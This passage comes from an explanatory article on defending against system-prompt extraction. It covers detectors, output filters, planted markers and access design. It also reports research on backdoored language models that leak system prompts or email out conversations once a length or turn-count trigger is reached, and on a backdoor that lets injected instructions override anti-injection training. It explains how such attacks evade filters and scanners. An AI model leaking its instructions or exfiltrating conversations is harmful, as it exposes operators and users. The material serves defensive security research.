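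AREA is mainly for companies that host the model, because the soft prompt enters the model as vectors and most customers of a commercial model can send only text. When the researchers converted the soft prompt to ordinary tokens to test it in a text-only agent framework, it still reduced leakage substantially. Each system prompt needs its own soft prompt, so an operator who rewrites the system prompt will probably have to train a new one.

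### Detecting extraction queries

An operator can try to block the attacker's messages before they reach the model, instead of strengthening the model itself. General prompt-injection detectors don't work well for this task. Yang and colleagues found that one of them, DataSentinel, caught only 38.3% of their extraction queries, because it checks for attempts to hijack the model's task, which many extraction queries don't involve.

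AdvGuard, which Nayan and colleagues published in October 2026, looks at single messages and at how the messages in a session relate to one another. It works in four steps:

1. A small language model, fine-tuned on known attacks, gives each message a risk score from 0 to 1. AdvGuard blocks messages that score above 0.8.
2. AdvGuard turns each remaining message into a vector and finds the most similar earlier message in the session. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, it links the two. Repeated attempts to extract the prompt therefore form growing clusters.
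3. Each cluster's score is the sum of the similarities along its links. Once a cluster has 30 messages, a statistical test checks whether its score is unusually high compared with the others.
4. A neural network examines the pattern of links in the suspicious clusters. If it classifies a cluster as an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

The last step is needed because innocent users also send many similar messages, for example while revising a letter. Four links with a similarity of 0.8 each add up to 3.2 whether each message resembles the previous one or all of them resemble the first. The neural network can distinguish these patterns, although neither pattern is suspicious by itself.

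The researchers tested AdvGuard on queries from four published attacks mixed with ordinary requests, at a ratio of one to nine. It detected 91% to 100% of the attack queries and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the ordinary ones. PromptGuard, which judges each message separately, caught about 95% of one set of attack queries but only 35% of those from LeakAgent, an attack that uses reinforcement learning. AdvGuard still detected almost all attacks of a type left out of its training.

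A false alarm rate of 3.4% is high for a public chatbot. A service with 100,000 ordinary messages a day would block up to 3,400 of them, and perhaps more if a false alarm ended the session.

In one test, PLeak and LeakAgent sent their queries through AdvGuard and adjusted them in response to its refusals. They recovered the exact prompt at most 1% of the time, compared with 73% to 95% without a defence. But neither was designed to evade AdvGuard. An attacker who knew about the defence could spread the attempts over several accounts, which AdvGuard treats as unrelated. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that it makes the attack slower and more expensive.

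Attacks that need only a few messages are a more serious problem, because a cluster with fewer than 30 messages never reaches the third step. Only the first step protects against these attacks, and it caught 95% or more of the queries in one set of tests but 69% in another. If each attempt had an independent 69% chance of being caught, an attacker who tried five different wordings would get at least one through 84% of the time (1 − 0.69⁵). All the test prompts were in English, but more than half of the Nevan agent's successes involved another language.

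### Output filters and planted markers

An output filter examines the model's answer before the user sees it. Because the operator has the system prompt, the filter can search the answer for passages from it. A simple version takes every sequence of five consecutive words in the prompt and calculates what share of them appears in the answer.

The garden shop's prompt from the previous section shows how this works: "You are Pip, a garden shop's assistant. Recommend only plants we sell. Never discuss refunds. The staff code is FERN4821." It has 20 words, so it contains 20 − 5 + 1 = 16 five-word sequences. The filter ignores capitals and punctuation.

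| Answer | Matching sequences | Score | Reveals the staff code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole prompt, word for word | 16 of 16 | 100% | Yes |
| The whole prompt in French | 0 of 16 | 0% | Yes |
| "We recommend only plants we sell." | 1 of 16 | 6% | No |

The French version contains everything a thief or competitor would want, but only "Pip" and "FERN4821" stay the same, so no five-word sequence matches and the translation scores lower than the harmless sentence. If the shop blocks every answer with a match, the bot can't explain its own policy. If the shop blocks only answers that score 25% or more, an attacker can extract the prompt in three pieces of up to seven words, since seven consecutive words contain only three of the 16 sequences. The filter could add up matches over the whole conversation, but that would not help with translations.

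Filters reduced leaks in the tests by Nayan and colleagues. With a filter that removes leaked text from the answers, PLeak and LeakAgent recovered the exact prompt between 0% and 19% of the time. But similarity in meaning remained between 0.33 and 0.63, so the answers still conveyed much of the content in other words.

PromptKeeper uses the statistical likelihood of an answer, rather than word matching, to judge whether the system prompt has leaked. If it detects a leak, it generates a new answer with a dummy prompt. Nayan and colleagues found that it stopped nearly all exact leaks. In tests by Yang and colleagues, it hardly helped on Llama-3.1-8B and made ordinary answers considerably worse on all three models. They attribute this to open-ended tasks, where normal answers vary so much that the method mistakes many for leaks.

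A planted marker is a random string that the operator puts in the system prompt and that has no other use. Normal answers should never contain it, so a filter that blocks any answer containing the marker will raise almost no false alarms. In the garden shop's prompt, the staff code would work as a marker because translation into French leaves it unchanged, but a real marker, unlike a staff code, should be worthless to a thief. If each version of the prompt has its own marker, the operator can also search for the markers online after a leak to find out which version got out.

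A marker works only if it appears intact in the model's output. A paraphrase leaves it out, as does a request for just one section of the prompt, and an exact search misses it if the model writes it backwards or with spaces. If the application displays its answer word by word, the marker has to come near the start of the prompt, or the user will have read most of the text before the filter finds it. None of the three studies measured how often markers catch leaks.

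### Designing the application so that a leak reveals little

All of these defences can fail, so OWASP recommends limiting the harm when they do. In 2025 it advised developers to keep credentials out of the prompt and to enforce permissions in ordinary, auditable software. According to Invicti, the 2026 edition of its guidance tells developers to "design under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable".

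For the shop's support bot, this means moving both the database password and the decision about access out of the prompt. The customer logs in, and the shop's server records who they are. When the customer asks about an order, the model sends only the order number to a lookup tool. The tool's code takes the customer's identity from the login, checks that the order belongs to them and connects to the database with a password the model never receives. An attacker who extracts the prompt learns that a lookup tool exists. If the attacker then persuades the model to request someone else's order, the tool's code rejects the request.

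OWASP also recommends separate agents for tasks that need different levels of access, each with only the permissions it requires. For example, an agent that answers questions about plants does not need access to orders. SecureFlag extends the principle to tool descriptions, which should cover only the tools needed for the task and not mention users' roles or access requirements. In one of its scenarios, a leaked prompt contains the internal code for premium customers, and an attacker uses the code to pose as a premium customer. This would not work if the server looked up each customer's status itself.

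This advice would have kept access keys and developers' home addresses out of the prompts that Yang and colleagues extracted. It would have done much less to protect the applications' working logic, which every leaked prompt revealed. Some of that logic can move into code. For example, a shop could calculate discounts on its server and give the model only the result, although a customer could still work out the formula from enough quotes. But instructions about tone, the order of questions or how to handle an unusual complaint have to stay in the prompt.

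Preventing extraction is still worthwhile for a company whose product depends on such instructions, though Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their leakage scores don't measure how useful the leaked text would be to an attacker. Replacing the prompt with vectors, as PromptObfuscation does, protects the wording best but works better for simple prompts than for complex ones. In a trial with three agents, PromptObfuscation preserved the behaviour of one with a short persona prompt but substantially degraded that of one with a long set of detailed rules, the kind of prompt a competitor would have most reason to copy.

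## MetaBackdoor: a backdoor that discloses the system prompt

*MetaBackdoor* (2026), a May preprint by Wen, Russinovich and colleagues from Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo, describes a backdoor that makes a model print its system prompt once the user's message reaches a certain length, whatever the message says. Most attempts to extract a system prompt begin with a request that the model could refuse, but this attack doesn't need one. The attacker tampers with the model during training, and the leak happens later, when the model is in use.

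### How length can be a trigger

A language model processes all the tokens of its input in parallel, so it needs separate information about their order. Many current models get it from rotary position embedding (RoPE). To decide how much attention one token pays to another, the model compares a vector q from the first token, at position m, with a vector k from the second, at position n. RoPE rotates each vector by an angle proportional to its position before the comparison. Moving both tokens along by the same amount changes nothing, so the result depends on the distance between them:

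attention score = qᵀ R(n − m) k

Here, R(n − m) is the rotation for that distance. The greatest distance between two tokens is 49 in a message of 50 tokens and 89 in a message of 90. The model therefore receives different information from a long message than from a short one, even if both contain only ordinary words. Fine-tuning can train the model to respond to that difference with a particular behaviour.

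The attacker can make the backdoor respond to one exact length, to a range of lengths, or to every length above a threshold. In the first experiments, the models sorted news stories into four topics. The researchers trained them on 3,000 correctly labelled stories and 300 stories of the trigger length, all with the same label. The poisoned stories contained no special word or symbol for a filter to find.

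The attack succeeded more than 96% of the time with every type of trigger on Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Olmo-3-7B. A clean model gave the attacker's label 25% of the time, because that label was correct for a quarter of the stories. Gemma's accuracy on stories without the trigger fell by less than one percentage point.

With only 90 poisoned examples, the attack still succeeded 91% of the time on average. Help Net Security repeats 90 as the number of examples needed to plant the backdoor, but that figure comes from the news task, not from the experiments on leaking prompts. If the clean set was the usual 3,000 stories, the 90 examples were about 3% of the data, a large share for an outsider to contribute.

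Ordinary training data could also weaken the backdoor, because every long request with a normal answer is a counterexample to the behavior the attacker wants the model to learn. When the researchers mixed in 100 such examples, the success rate fell to 78% when the trigger was an exact length, but only to 95% when it was a length threshold. A real fine-tuning dataset might contain thousands of these examples, more than the researchers tested.

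### What the model measures

The researchers then checked that the model was responding to distance. They gave texts of 30 to 60 tokens to a Gemma model with a threshold of 90 tokens, and changed only the tokens' position numbers.

Adding 40 or 80 to every position didn't change how often the model gave the attacker's label, which stayed at 24.2%, the same as with normal numbering. Doubling the spacing between positions raised the rate to 81.7%, and tripling the spacing raised it to 100%. These results fit the formula. At double spacing, a 50-token text spans 98 positions, more than the 89 that a 90-token text spans normally. At triple spacing, even a 31-token text spans 90.

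Padding a short text with 50 tokens that the model was told to ignore did not activate the backdoor either. The trigger therefore depends on the distance between tokens that the model attends to, not on the physical length of the input.

A clean model also encodes input length in its early layers, but the information fades in later layers as the model computes its answer. Fine-tuning preserved this signal through to the last layer, where a simple classifier could tell long inputs from short ones with an AUROC of 1.0 in the backdoored model and 0.90 in the clean one.

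### Copying prompts the model has never seen

For the prompt leak, the researchers took a dataset of programming requests and paired those longer than 64 tokens with one of ten common system prompts. They trained the model to answer these requests with a fixed opening phrase followed by the exact text of the system prompt. They then tested the model with system prompts it had not seen in training, and counted a leak only if the answer contained the whole prompt word for word.

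The model had learned to copy whatever system prompt was in its context. It leaked the new prompts in 15% of tests at 60 tokens, 95% at 66, and 100% at both 67 and 68. Whenever it produced the opening phrase, it copied the prompt correctly. An attacker can therefore plant the backdoor without knowing which company will use the model or what its instructions will be.

*MetaBackdoor* also reports tests with random strings of letters and digits as system prompts. These were harder to copy exactly, but accuracy above the threshold remained high. A model that can invent a plausible system prompt still can't guess a random string, so it must have copied these from its context.

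The 15% at 60 tokens shows that the boundary is blurred. Neighbouring positions produce similar rotations, so the model can't easily distinguish 63 tokens from 64. Training on more examples close to the threshold sharpened the boundary in the news task but made the backdoor somewhat less reliable.

A threshold of 64 tokens is also impractical for a real attack. It is only about 50 English words, so many ordinary users would trigger the backdoor and someone would soon report it. An attacker could choose a much higher threshold or require a second condition. The researchers tried requiring a short code at the start of the message as well as the length. At first the model sometimes reacted to the code alone, because a distinctive token is easier to learn than a length. Adding more harmless examples near the threshold corrected this.

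The prompt leak partly survived further training. The researchers fine-tuned the backdoored model on clean news classification, a task unrelated to programming or system prompts. When a message was long enough, the model still printed its system prompt about 40% of the time instead of naming a topic. Its accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model that had never had the backdoor, so a company that checked only accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

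### A conversation that sets off the backdoor

A chat's context grows with every message, so a user can reach the threshold just by continuing to talk. The researchers trained a model to add an email command to its answer once the context reached the threshold. The body of the email was the conversation so far. They tested the model on simulated conversations.

| Length of the conversation | Trials | Model wrote the email command | Command contained the conversation |
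|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37% | 37% |
| 700 tokens or more | 32 | 78% | 75% |

The 75% comes from 24 successes in 32 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be between 58% and 87%. The researchers also compared only the first 30 tokens of the email with the conversation. That is about 4% of a 700-token conversation, so the test doesn't show whether the model copied the rest.

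No email was sent in the experiment, which Wen and colleagues call a proof of concept "rather than … a guaranteed exfiltration pipeline". They do not assume that an application would carry out every command the model writes, and they say the danger depends on the model, how the application picks tokens and handles tool calls, and what the conversations look like. In *Kerkoporta*, by contrast, real coding harnesses accepted the backdoored tool calls, with success rates of up to 96.2%, but the trigger was a piece of text that had to appear in the agent's context.

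### Three defences and a simpler test

The researchers first tried ONION, a defence that deletes words that make a text unusually hard to predict, assuming that triggers are odd words. At its strictest setting, it reduced attack success from 100% to 90.5%. Even this small drop occurred only because deleting words shortened the texts from 100 tokens to about 90 on average, which took some of them below the length threshold.

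BAIT, a scanner that tries to reconstruct a backdoor's payload, flagged none of the backdoored models. It either found no suspicious output or proposed one unrelated to the payload. The researchers ran it on backdoors with a threshold of 90 tokens, not on the prompt leak, whose threshold was 64. The prompt leak always begins with the same phrase, which might make it easier for BAIT to detect.

STRIP mixes the input with random other texts and measures how much the model's answer varies, expressed as entropy. Entropy near zero means the answer stays almost the same whatever text is added, so a trigger is probably controlling it. For inputs of 65 to 70 tokens, the entropy was 0.01 in the backdoored model and 0.79 in a clean one, a clear sign of a backdoor. For inputs of 25 to 34 tokens, the figures were 1.04 and 0.98, too close for STRIP to distinguish the models.

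The difference arose because each text STRIP added was about 60 tokens long, which pushed the longer inputs well past the 90-token threshold and set off the backdoor. With a higher threshold, STRIP would have missed the backdoor. It could also miss a backdoor triggered by one exact length, since the added text would push inputs past that length.

Microsoft's scanner has no trigger text to recover here, but *MetaBackdoor* doesn't claim that the backdoor is undetectable. A tester who suspects a length trigger can make the same request in messages of different lengths and look for a sudden change in the answers. Help Net Security suggests comparing messages of 500 and 5,000 tokens. This is far easier than guessing a phrase, because there are only a few thousand lengths to try but more than 10²² possible five-token strings. To test for a prompt leak, the tester can put a random marker in the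 system prompt and search the answers for it. Testing becomes much harder if the backdoor also requires a secret word.

Testing single messages of different lengths would also miss a backdoor triggered by the number of turns in the conversation. In *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) planted one that activated from the model's ninth reply onward, with an average success rate of 98%. It worked at the ninth reply whether the conversation was about 1,800 or 3,900 tokens long, and almost never activated at the eighth, even after 3,800 tokens. The paper dates from January 2026, so MetaBackdoor's was not the first trigger without words. In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), the trigger is a word in one of the model's earlier answers, so the user doesn't have to type it either.

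### Why refusal training doesn't address the leak

Developers train models to refuse requests for their system prompt by pairing suspicious requests with refusals. But a user who triggers MetaBackdoor may only be asking for help with a long piece of code. That message doesn't ask for the prompt, so it isn't the kind the model was trained to refuse, or the kind that detectors flag when they screen users' messages for extraction attempts.

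Wen's team did not test refusal training against the backdoor. Long examples in that training might weaken the backdoor by accident, but developers who don't know the trigger can't train against it directly, as with Anthropic's sleeper agents.

Checking the output is more promising, because a simple text filter works best against word-for-word copies like these. The filter must also check tool calls, or the model could send the prompt out in an email. An attacker who expected a filter could try training the model to translate or encode the prompt before disclosing it.

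### A backdoor for injected instructions

Seven months before MetaBackdoor, *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) described a different way to combine tampering during training with an attack during use. The backdoor makes a model ignore the user's request and obey any instruction between two copies of a trigger phrase. An attacker can put such an instruction on a web page and wait for the model to read it, or type it into the chat.

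The researchers poisoned 2% of 100,000 fine-tuning examples. The planted instructions were harmless, and the model learned only to give them priority. The researchers then applied two defences, StruQ and SecAlign, which train a model to follow the original instruction and ignore any in the data it reads. In a test where the injected text told the model to output a phishing address, SecAlign reduced the success rate of ordinary injections to 0.4% or less, but the backdoored instructions still worked about 98% of the time.

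The team also put a password in the system prompt, told the model not to reveal it, and tried to extract it in 208 test cases. The table compares the backdoor with the most successful of five ordinary kinds of injection.

| Model | Defence | Best ordinary injection | Injection with the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | StruQ | 18.3% | 73.6% |
| Same | SecAlign | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 27.4% | 88.9% |
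| Same | SecAlign | 55.8% | 63.5% |
| Llama3-8B | StruQ | 32.2% | 81.7% |
| Same | SecAlign | 11.5% | 59.1% |

This is the closest evidence that training a model to resist injection doesn't remove a backdoor that leaks secrets. The evidence is weakest for Mistral with SecAlign, because ordinary injection already obtained the password more than half the time and the backdoor added little.

The backdoor by Chen's team is more flexible than MetaBackdoor because the attacker can wait until after the model's release to decide what it should do. But somebody has to place the trigger phrase and the instruction where the model will read them, and a defender who knows the phrase can search for it. MetaBackdoor can do only what the attacker trained it to do, but an ordinary user can set it off without any text from the attacker.

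When Chen and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of the data for Qwen2-7B, the phishing attack worked about as well as with 2%. With 0.1%, or about 100 examples, it worked roughly 70% of the time, and StruQ reduced that rate to about 7%. The payload and trigger were different from MetaBackdoor's, but this result suggests that 90 poisoned examples could have much less effect in a large general dataset than they had among a few thousand news stories.
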